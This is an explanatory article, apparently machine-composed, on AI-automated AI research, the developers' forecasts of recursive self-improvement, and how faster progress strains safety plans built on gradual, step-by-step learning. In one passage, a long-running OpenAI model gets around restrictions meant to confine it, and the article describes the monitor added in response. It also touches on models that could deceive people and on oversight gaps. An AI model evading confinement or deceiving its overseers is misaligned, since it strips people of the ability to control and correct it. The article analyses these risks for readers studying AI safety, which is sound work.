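# AI-accelerated AI research and the assumption of gradual progress in developers' safety plans

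## Why developers plan for gradual progress and why automated research disturbs the plan

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three plan to make advanced AI safe in steps, by studying the current generation of models, fixing its problems and applying the lessons to the next. They also expect automated AI research, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and engineering, from writing code to choosing experiments. That could bring each new generation sooner and leave less time to learn from the one before.

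### What goes into a new model

Building a frontier model takes engineering and research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the ideas to try next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that independent experts write for governments, describes several stages of training. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model processes this data and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its weights), which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers, and alternate between post-training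 and testing until the model meets their specifications. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic notes that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design underlying current frontier models, come years apart. Most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and the company says Claude now excels at this work.

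*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind researchers' safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people across most mental work. It attributes the long run of AI progress to data, better algorithms and compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Researchers have found that more compute improves performance by fairly predictable amounts. They call these patterns scaling laws, although they are observed regularities and could break down at larger scales.

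Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate for language models at about threefold a year, though the data are compatible with anything from twofold to sixfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a twofold gain in efficiency counts as twice the compute. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

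That multiplication treats the two inputs as independent, but they may not be. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the key innovations of that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Their further experiments suggest that much of the remainder comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute. An AI researcher limited to small experiments might therefore find smaller gains than the headline rate implies.

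### The case for learning one model at a time

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes it as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Developers produce a model's behaviour by repeating a simple optimisation step on a vast scale, not by writing it line by line, and the results of large training runs sometimes surprise them. Pachocki sees generalisation as the central difficulty, because a model may fail to apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike those it was trained on. No satisfactory theory predicts when this will happen, so developers have to test for it.

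Anthropic built its research programme on that idea. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that science and engineering seldom move quickly without close contact with the thing under study, and that it is hard to plan methods for finding and fixing safety problems far in advance. It also says the company wants to study the strongest models because some safety methods work only on large models and the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology.

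OpenAI came to a similar method by changing its mind about how AI develops. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once pictured AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a developer can only rehearse for the moment and should treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did when it at first held back GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the developer releases a model, watches how people use it, and corrects it. OpenAI's older *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a more modest reason, that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum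 very difficult".

Fortune (2025) reported in March that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had accused the company of rewriting its own history in the newer account. He also thought the account tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His second complaint holds even if progress is smooth, because that would make a release more informative but wouldn't determine how much evidence of safety a company needs beforehand.

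Developers can work in steps without waiting for a disaster. Shah and colleagues reject waiting to observe a harm before responding if it could be severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They want developers to foresee such dangers from trends in what models can do. If progress is gradual, developers need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and can leave more distant ones until better evidence exists.

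OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full turn of the cycle. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that the company's tests had missed, and once got around the restrictions meant to confine it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence that the method can work, though it worked here because the company could recover from the first failures.

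### Two conditions

The method works only if the next model resembles the last one closely enough for the lesson to hold, and if people have time to learn the lesson before the next model arrives.

Developers themselves have doubts about how closely future models will resemble earlier ones. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Anthropic warned in 2023 that some problems might appear only once systems are clever enough to deceive people, and that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, several safe generations of models would be weak evidence that a very powerful one would be safe.

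The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects to the whole procedure. MIRI argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid that outcome. MIRI and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether anyone could learn this without building strong models. Anthropic doubts it, while MIRI holds that the danger justifies waiting anyway.

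People argue less about the need for time, perhaps because developers have had time so far. In the 2026 episode, OpenAI's staff had to notice the failures, write tests, retrain the model, build a monitor and try it out. A developer can do all that when model generations are many months apart, but if they were only weeks apart, it would still be repairing one model when the next was already in use.

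### Safety frameworks

Each of the three companies has turned part of this reasoning into a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and the policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

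Developers' safety plans center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger further safeguards, reports or decisions. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer chooses tests as proxies for the ability, runs them on new models, and adds protections when the scores suggest a model is too close to the threshold. These protections may include filters on what the model will answer and tighter security to prevent thieves from copying its weights. Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare the protections in advance, based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

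Such a scheme requires some idea of how much models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale". In the same update it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The company has since rewritten the policy, but the episode shows why such an interval is hard to set. Six months may be sensible at one rate of progress but far too long if progress speeds up.

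### How research by AI could feed on itself

Automated research could leave developers less time than they planned for, because it creates a feedback loop. As AI systems write more of the code and run more of the experiments, a developer tries more ideas each month and finds better training methods sooner. Those methods lead sooner to a more capable model, which does a larger share of the next round of research. The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines.

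Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current term for AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. "Full" RSI means that they do so without human involvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, a news report from June 2026, highlighted Anthropic's illustration, in which each version of Claude could build the next.

The companies anticipated this problem. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems "especially swift". Shah and colleagues find a runaway loop plausible and say it would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Their dates and degrees of confidence differ.

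The loop would probably improve algorithms first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a chip factory takes three to five years to build, whereas a developer can use a better training method on the chips it already has. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold in a year. If automated research made efficiency improve five times as fast while compute grew as before, the same twelvefold increase would take a little over four months. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason to doubt that efficiency could so easily outpace compute.

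Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, judges it "plausible but uncertain" that the loop could sustain its own acceleration on fixed hardware. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, and compares a closed loop of AI research to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, arguing that the loop would yield noise without varied input from outside. But even an acceleration well short of an explosion could disrupt the safety plan. A single, lasting doubling of the pace would halve the time available for learning from each model.

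### Faster research and sudden jumps

The worry about faster research is separate from the worry that a model's abilities may suddenly generalise during training. A model might become able to do a whole class of tasks that its predecessor could not, even if research continued at its usual speed. In 2023, Anthropic mentioned "sudden, unpredictable changes" as one way in which large models differ from small ones.

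Shah and colleagues searched the literature for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent accuracy on a task in one increase of scale, and found only a few. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task from a contest to find weaknesses in language models. Each jump followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute, so models of intermediate size might have shown more gradual improvement. Scores averaged over many tasks rose more smoothly. Some apparent jumps also come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. The researchers concede that this does not resolve the problem, since people often care about all-or-nothing success. A program that nearly works may be useless, for example, even if a working version would be dangerous.

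A sudden jump in capability would make a new model much less like the one before it, even if people did all the research and generations came years apart. Automated research could leave developers too little time to learn from one model before the next arrives, even if each were only slightly stronger than the last. Wider safety margins help with sudden jumps, but if time is too short, a developer has to test faster or build more slowly.

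Whether a company can consistently plan on gradual progress while forecasting that its own systems will speed that progress up depends on what it means by "gradual". The word may describe progress over calendar time, progress relative to the compute and effort that go into the models, or the amount of change between one round of testing and the next. A company that expects a steady pace over calendar time contradicts itself if it also forecasts acceleration. It can consistently expect models to improve smoothly with compute and effort, but it still has to explain how anyone will learn from each model in the time that remains.

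## The developers' forecasts of automated AI research

How much time developers will have to learn from each model depends on how soon AI systems take over AI research and how much of it they take over. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates, but their statements are hard to compare, partly because companies use the same terms differently. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some developers use "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that does so fully autonomously.

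### Four events

Discussions of automated research often run together four events:

- An assistant carries out tasks that a person has set. The person decides what needs doing and judges the result.
- A system runs whole projects. It takes a research question, designs and runs the experiments, and decides what to try next, while people still choose the questions.
- AI systems do all of a company's research, including the choice of questions, so the work could go on without human researchers.
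- A model builds its successor unaided. Someone tells it to make a better version of itself and it does the rest.

They could happen in a different order. For example, a model might train a somewhat better successor using known methods while a company still relied on people for its best new ideas.

The kind of statement also matters. A goal is what a company is trying to do, and a company may set one that it has an even chance of missing. A forecast is what somebody believes will happen, ideally with a probability. An official position represents the whole company, unlike a co-founder's newsletter.

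### OpenAI's two goals

When OpenAI announced its goals in an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He gave no probability, and "plausible" is weaker than "likely".

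The intern is an assistant for set tasks, but the 2028 system is harder to define because OpenAI's leaders have described it in several ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that Pachocki, the chief scientist, presented it as a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects. By March 2026 he was speaking of "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*), which sounds closer to automating a company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, instead described an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". All three descriptions are of a system that runs whole projects. None requires a model to build its successor unaided, and OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach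 full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Anthropic's leaders and Anthropic

Anthropic's most precise forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder who heads the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter in May 2026, Clark (2026) gave a 60 per cent or higher chance that a frontier model could autonomously train its own successor by the end of 2028. He gave a 30 per cent chance for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He thought a smaller model might train its successor from start to finish sooner, within a year or two, because frontier models cost far more and take a great deal of skilled human work.

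His forecast is about what a system could do, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it as the chance of an event, a model "fully training its successor". If a company had a system with this ability but never let it run without people, the forecast would come true and outsiders might not know.

Clark also calls the same milestone "no-human-involved AI R&D", which treats a model building its successor unaided as the same thing as automating all research. His own argument gives a reason to distinguish the two. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that engineering drives most progress. He cites the growing length of tasks that models complete about half the time, from about 30 seconds of a person's time in 2022 to about 12 hours by spring 2026. But he judged in May that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. If both judgments are right, a model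 could improve itself using known methods before it could replace a company's best researchers, though progress would be slower than with new ideas.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that earlier attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Clark could accept that, since his forecast needs few such leaps. His forecast is more useful than most because a miss would be informative. He says that if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

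Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mostly forecast something broader than automated AI research. By "powerful AI" he means, roughly, systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and he imagines millions of them working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei was more guarded in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that powerful AI could be one or two years away or "considerably further out". In the essay, he asks readers to suppose that the country of geniuses appears in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported this hypothetical as a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two. The introduction to a later interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*,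 says he expects it in "just a few years".

Powerful AI does not correspond exactly to any of the four events, although a country of geniuses could presumably do all of a company's research. Amodei addressed the unaided successor elsewhere in the essay, in a passage reproduced in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He wrote that the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next "may be only 1–2 years away", which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Clark put the chance at 30 per cent for 2027, so the two forecasts may agree if Amodei meant a chance of about one in three.

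Anthropic's official position is vaguer than either man's. *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote the month after his own forecast, gives no probability or date for full recursive self-improvement, which a timeline of the company's work marks as "20XX?". Anthropic calls this outcome "not inevitable" but says it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It describes three possible futures. It considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points towards the future in which AI does much of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results. This doesn't contradict Clark's forecast, since that future could come first and last only a year or two, but his 60 per cent is not Anthropic's estimate.

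### Google DeepMind's missing date

Google DeepMind's leaders have been more willing to give a date for AGI than for self-improvement. Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, said in May 2026 that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 was now possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He described the present as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive, and gave no date for anything stronger. He had just told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that "singularity", which many people use for runaway self-improvement, meant to him "the era that we're in".

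At Davos that January, he had mentioned a different kind of self-improvement. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning in use after training. A model that learns this way changes between releases, but it does not necessarily do any AI research.

Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, in August 2026, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory. In November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains and more frequent releases. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he also said that agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models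 and used it to run experiments. But he thought the laboratory was still far from a full cycle in which a system develops successive generations without people, and he did not intend to give up human supervision altogether.

Those remarks are consistent if "self-improvement" is taken in its looser sense. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) described the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. An agent that runs experiments on its own share of chips may be more than an assistant, but Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents controlled or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automation. Clark called Google DeepMind the "most circumspect" of the three companies, and its leaders' statements support that description.

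### The statements side by side

| Who and when | Kind of statement | What is to happen | Place among the four events | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal | Research intern | Assistant for set tasks | By September 2026; no probability |
| Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal | Automated AI researcher | System that runs whole projects | By March 2028; no probability |
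| Anthropic, March 2025 | Official position | Powerful AI | None; a level of general ability | Late 2026 or early 2027; no probability |
| Amodei, Anthropic, January 2026 | Personal forecast | One generation of AI autonomously builds the next | Unaided successor | Perhaps in one to two years; no probability |
| Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | Personal forecast | Frontier model able to train its successor | Unaided successor, which he equates with full automation | 30% for 2027; 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
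| Anthropic, June 2026 | Official position | Full recursive self-improvement | Unaided successor | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind, May 2026 | Personal forecast | AGI | None; a level of general ability | Around 2030, possibly 2029; no probability |
| Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Assessment of the present | Full cycle of self-improvement | Unaided successor | "Far" off; no date |

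Only Clark gave a probability with the forecast. Nobody listed in the table gave a separate date for automating all of a company's research, although the safety plans depend heavily on when that happens. Once AI systems choose the research questions as well as answer them, the pace of research no longer depends on how fast people can work.

### The record so far

OpenAI's goal of building a research intern is the only one of the dated goals and forecasts for automated research whose target date has arrived. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks while a person directs it, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

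Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result. However, the standard dates from at least March, when Heaven reported the same scale of task, a few days of a person's work.

The definition is easy to satisfy because it specifies no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months of its data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need correcting too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it does suggest that the agents were some way from handling several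 days of work reliably.

The same publication is less informative about the March 2028 goal. A system that runs whole projects has to decide which results to trust and what to do next, and high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* described the intern as a layer of parallel workers around human researchers, who decide what needs doing. Meeting the first goal on time is some evidence that OpenAI can judge its own progress, but the second goal requires a different ability.

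Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude wrote 90 per cent or more of the company's code. When Anthropic measured the code merged into its main codebase, it found that Claude had written more than 80 per cent as of May 2026. The company explained that the leaders' figure included scripts and experimental code, and that its own method undercounted Claude's share. Two honest ways of counting present work still differed by about ten points, and forecasts of future autonomy leave far more room for interpretation. The period in which Anthropic forecasts powerful AI will arrive ends in early 2027, and people will probably disagree about whether the models available then qualify.

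### Forecasts and fundraising

A common objection is that the companies profit from such forecasts. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, came close to saying so. The Information reported from a conference in Berkeley that he called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for the industry's spending. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that he admitted current revenues did not sustain that spending, which could reach $205 billion in 2026 at Alphabet alone. If investors are paying for AI that improves itself, executives have a reason to make it sound close. Smaller companies have the same reason, including Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that Clark mentions had just raised $500 million to automate AI research.

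Axios raised a version of the objection with Clark, calling the Anthropic Institute's work on self-improvement partly "a positioning play" for a company whose brand is based on responsibility. Clark replied that the motive had always been to "tell the whole story", including the risks.

Some executives say things investors would not want to hear, which is better evidence of sincerity. Sekhon himself warned of an "air pocket" in which the money is spent and the revenue never arrives. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A sceptic can answer that a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and that OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals under rules that bind everyone. The forecast dates also give the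 sceptic some support. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relied on outside investors, name years, while Google DeepMind, which is backed by Alphabet's other businesses, names none for self-improvement.

A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive for making it. Clark says that he reasoned mainly from public papers, benchmarks and products, so outsiders can check his argument without trusting him. He also counts investment as a reason to expect progress, because hundreds of billions of dollars now back organisations that want to automate AI research. A forecast that helps raise money for chips and researchers may become more likely to come true as a result. It is sensible to give less weight to claims that only the company can check, such as OpenAI's assessment of its own automated research intern.

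## Three senses in which progress can be continuous

If the forecasts are roughly right and AI systems do most AI research within a few years, whether progress is still gradual will depend on what it is measured against, which people often don't specify. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of terms for the transition to powerful AI, grew out of its author's confusion about this. People argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff but, when the author asked for specifics, described something quite different from what the words suggested.

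Three meanings matter for the developers' safety plans:

- Continuity in inputs: capability rises smoothly on a graph against compute and research effort, whoever or whatever supplies the effort.
- Continuity in calendar time: capability rises at a pace, in months and years, close to its earlier pace.
- Continuity relative to oversight: capability changes little between one round of testing, review and correction and the next.

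In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no gaps, however steep it is. Continuity in inputs is close to this. The definitions for calendar time and oversight are stricter, because a steep enough curve violates them even if it has no gaps.

Most technologies improve smoothly with effort, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) explains why. A technology usually combines many small inventions and still works, though less well, without a few of them. Guns improved gradually, from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle. Nuclear weapons did not, because a chain reaction can't happen until every part is in place. Continuity in inputs could fail for AI if some important ability worked like a chain reaction. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities do not work that way, and make no assumption about calendar time.

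*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written work for errors. It uses "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

This gap can widen without any jump in capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point with two smooth curves, one for what AI can do and one for people's ability to control it. If AI's curve rises faster, the distance between them grows. The result is simple arithmetic and assumes that someone could measure both on the same scale, which would be hard, but it shows that smooth progress is not enough to keep AI under control.

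### How a smooth curve becomes steep

Let C be capability, E the total research input so far, and t time. If C is a smooth function of E, the chain rule of calculus gives the pace of progress:

dC/dt = (dC/dE) × (dE/dt)

Here dC/dE is the capability gained from one more unit of research, and dE/dt is the number of units the developer completes each month. Continuity in inputs restricts only dC/dE, but automated research raises dE/dt. If each unit adds as much capability as before and the developer completes ten times as many each month, capability grows ten times as fast.

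In a simple example, capability rises in ten equal steps, each of which takes twelve units of research. A company's human researchers always complete one unit a month. They do all the research for the first step, then AI systems supply 10 per cent of it for the second, 20 per cent for the third, and so on up to 90 per cent for the tenth. When AI supplies half, it adds one unit a month to the humans' one, so the step takes six months instead of twelve.

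| Step | AI's share of the research | Total research input (units) | Length of the step (months) | Month in which it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 24 | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 36 | 9.6 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 30% | 48 | 8.4 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 40% | 60 | 7.2 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 50% | 72 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 7 | 60% | 84 | 4.8 | 58.8 |
| 8 | 70% | 96 | 3.6 | 62.4 |
| 9 | 80% | 108 | 2.4 | 64.8 |
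| 10 | 90% | 120 | 1.2 | 66.0 |

The ten steps form a straight line on a graph of capability against research input, but a curve that bends sharply upwards on a graph of capability against time. The steps are all the same size, but the first takes a year, the ninth about ten weeks and the tenth about five. If the company reviewed its models every six months, it would find half a step of change at the first review and more than two and a half steps at the last.

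Near the end, the timing is very sensitive to AI's share of the research. Raising that share from 90 to 99 per cent would cut a step from five weeks to less than four days, although people might describe either share as "nearly all the research". Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, but this does not put the company at step nine, because code is only one part of the research input.

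In the example, human and AI work are interchangeable and every step is equally hard. If good ideas become harder to find, dC/dE falls, which could cancel out some or all of the effect of the extra research. So the example shows what continuity in inputs allows, but estimating the actual pace requires evidence.

Some past progress in machine learning has been both smooth and quick. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. In 2014 researchers used them to make poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. No single project leapt far ahead, because each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more compute.

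### Takeoff measured by the economy

In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build slightly worse AI first, which would already transform the economy.

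Even "slow" progress in this sense would be much faster than today's economic growth. World output grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Doubling it in four years would take about 19 per cent a year.

A takeoff can meet Christiano's definition and still be too fast for an institution to keep up with. Suppose that world output doubles from the start of 2030 to the end of 2033, and doubles again during 2034. If a legislature starts work on a law in January 2030 and needs five years to bring it into force, world output will have quadrupled by then, and the law may address the wrong systems.

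*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Pachocki and Clark, 2026) warns about this kind of delay. It calls for work on many laws, institutions and physical defences to start now, because that work may take years and would finish too late if it began only after the AI appeared.

Output is also a late signal. As *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out, AI's part of the economy could grow steadily for years and hardly affect total output until it was nearly as large as everything else. A reply to that post, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple case in which AI output triples every year and is simply added to human output. In the year after AI output equals human output, the total doubles from two units to four. Over the previous four years the total had also roughly doubled, as AI output grew from about a hundredth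 of human output to the same level. A little human growth would complete that earlier doubling, so the case only just qualifies as a slow takeoff.

If AI output grew fivefold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI output was only a third of human output. No four-year doubling would have come before it, so the takeoff would be fast. Both curves are smooth. The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 per cent, up from an earlier 30 per cent, with almost all of it close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

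A smooth takeoff may arrive sooner than a sudden one. If AI systems below human level already speed up research, human-level AI comes earlier than it would if research kept its old pace until then. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word "slow" for this reason.

In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, though nobody would want to ski down it. Alexander was discussing a forecast by Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

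### Growth that accelerates without limit

Suppose capability doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with the time halving at every doubling. An infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. No real process could complete the series, but a feedback loop in AI research might follow the first part of it.

If every doubling takes the same research input, progress stays continuous in inputs. It stops being continuous relative to oversight early, because a team that needs six months to review a model is behind by the third doubling.

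Continuity in calendar time is harder to judge. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classifies such growth as "continuous, but fast", because a single trend describes all of it. But after a few doublings, progress is far faster than it was at first, so it is no longer continuous in calendar time, even though no particular date marks the change. A company that had promised to act when progress became too fast would have to choose a date itself.

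The company might also fail to recognise the trend. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that progress can look gradual in hindsight, to people who know what to plot, but not at the time. If a developer discovers only later which input mattered, the steady growth of that input will not have warned it.

### When AI takes over the last human step

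Research consists of chains of tasks, and a chain can suddenly speed up when AI takes over the last task that people still do. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how firms hand such chains to AI. In the model, AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Adding a step saves a separate check but adds another chance of failure.

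If AI gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the whole chain correctly only about 35 per cent of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99 per cent raises that figure to about 90 per cent. Demirer and colleagues find that, as AI improves smoothly, the cheapest way to divide the steps between people and AI can stay the same for a while, and then several steps can pass to AI at once.

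They also found that, across business processes and occupations, the steps AI performs occur in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce. This supports the idea of chains, but it doesn't show how suddenly AI came to perform those steps. The finding also concerns work in general, not specifically the research that AI companies do.

Suppose one cycle of a research experiment takes people twenty days, including two days to check the result. If AI does the other eighteen days' work a hundred times faster, the cycle takes a little over two days, about nine times as fast as before. If AI then takes over the checking with the same speedup, the cycle falls to about five hours, and research suddenly becomes another eleven times faster. In practice, this last jump would be smaller because experiments also take time to run on chips.

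The growth rate of a model's capability jumps on the day of the change, though the capability itself does not. Progress therefore stops being continuous in calendar time on a date that people inside the company could identify. Progress is still continuous in inputs if "inputs" means completed research. That continuity looks much weaker if "inputs" means only chips and the quality of the AI, because a slight improvement in the AI has produced a large increase in research.

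Progress becomes less continuous relative to oversight, both because there is more work to check and because the company has just removed the person who checked it. The AI's own checks might be good enough to compensate, but someone would have to establish that before the handover.

### An advance that stays inside the company

Progress that seems gradual to a developer's own staff can look like a jump to outsiders. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that developers use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing.

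In the ten-step example, suppose the company releases its sixth model in month 54, keeps the next three for its own research, and releases the tenth in month 66. Over those twelve months, its staff work with four new models, each one step better than the last, while the public sees a single advance of four steps. The first step alone also took twelve months.

Progress is still continuous in inputs, although only the company knows the inputs and can confirm this. It is not continuous in calendar time for anyone. Whether it is continuous for oversight depends on who is doing the overseeing. The company's own reviewers still face one step at a time if they can finish a review in five weeks, but governments and outside testers have to deal with all four steps at once.

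Internal use can make a model safer. OpenAI discovered the misbehaviour of its long-running model during limited internal use, before the model could have affected most people. But a company that keeps its models to itself loses the help of outside users. Shah and colleagues point out that users are likely to discover abilities that the company has missed.

### A smooth average and one dangerous skill

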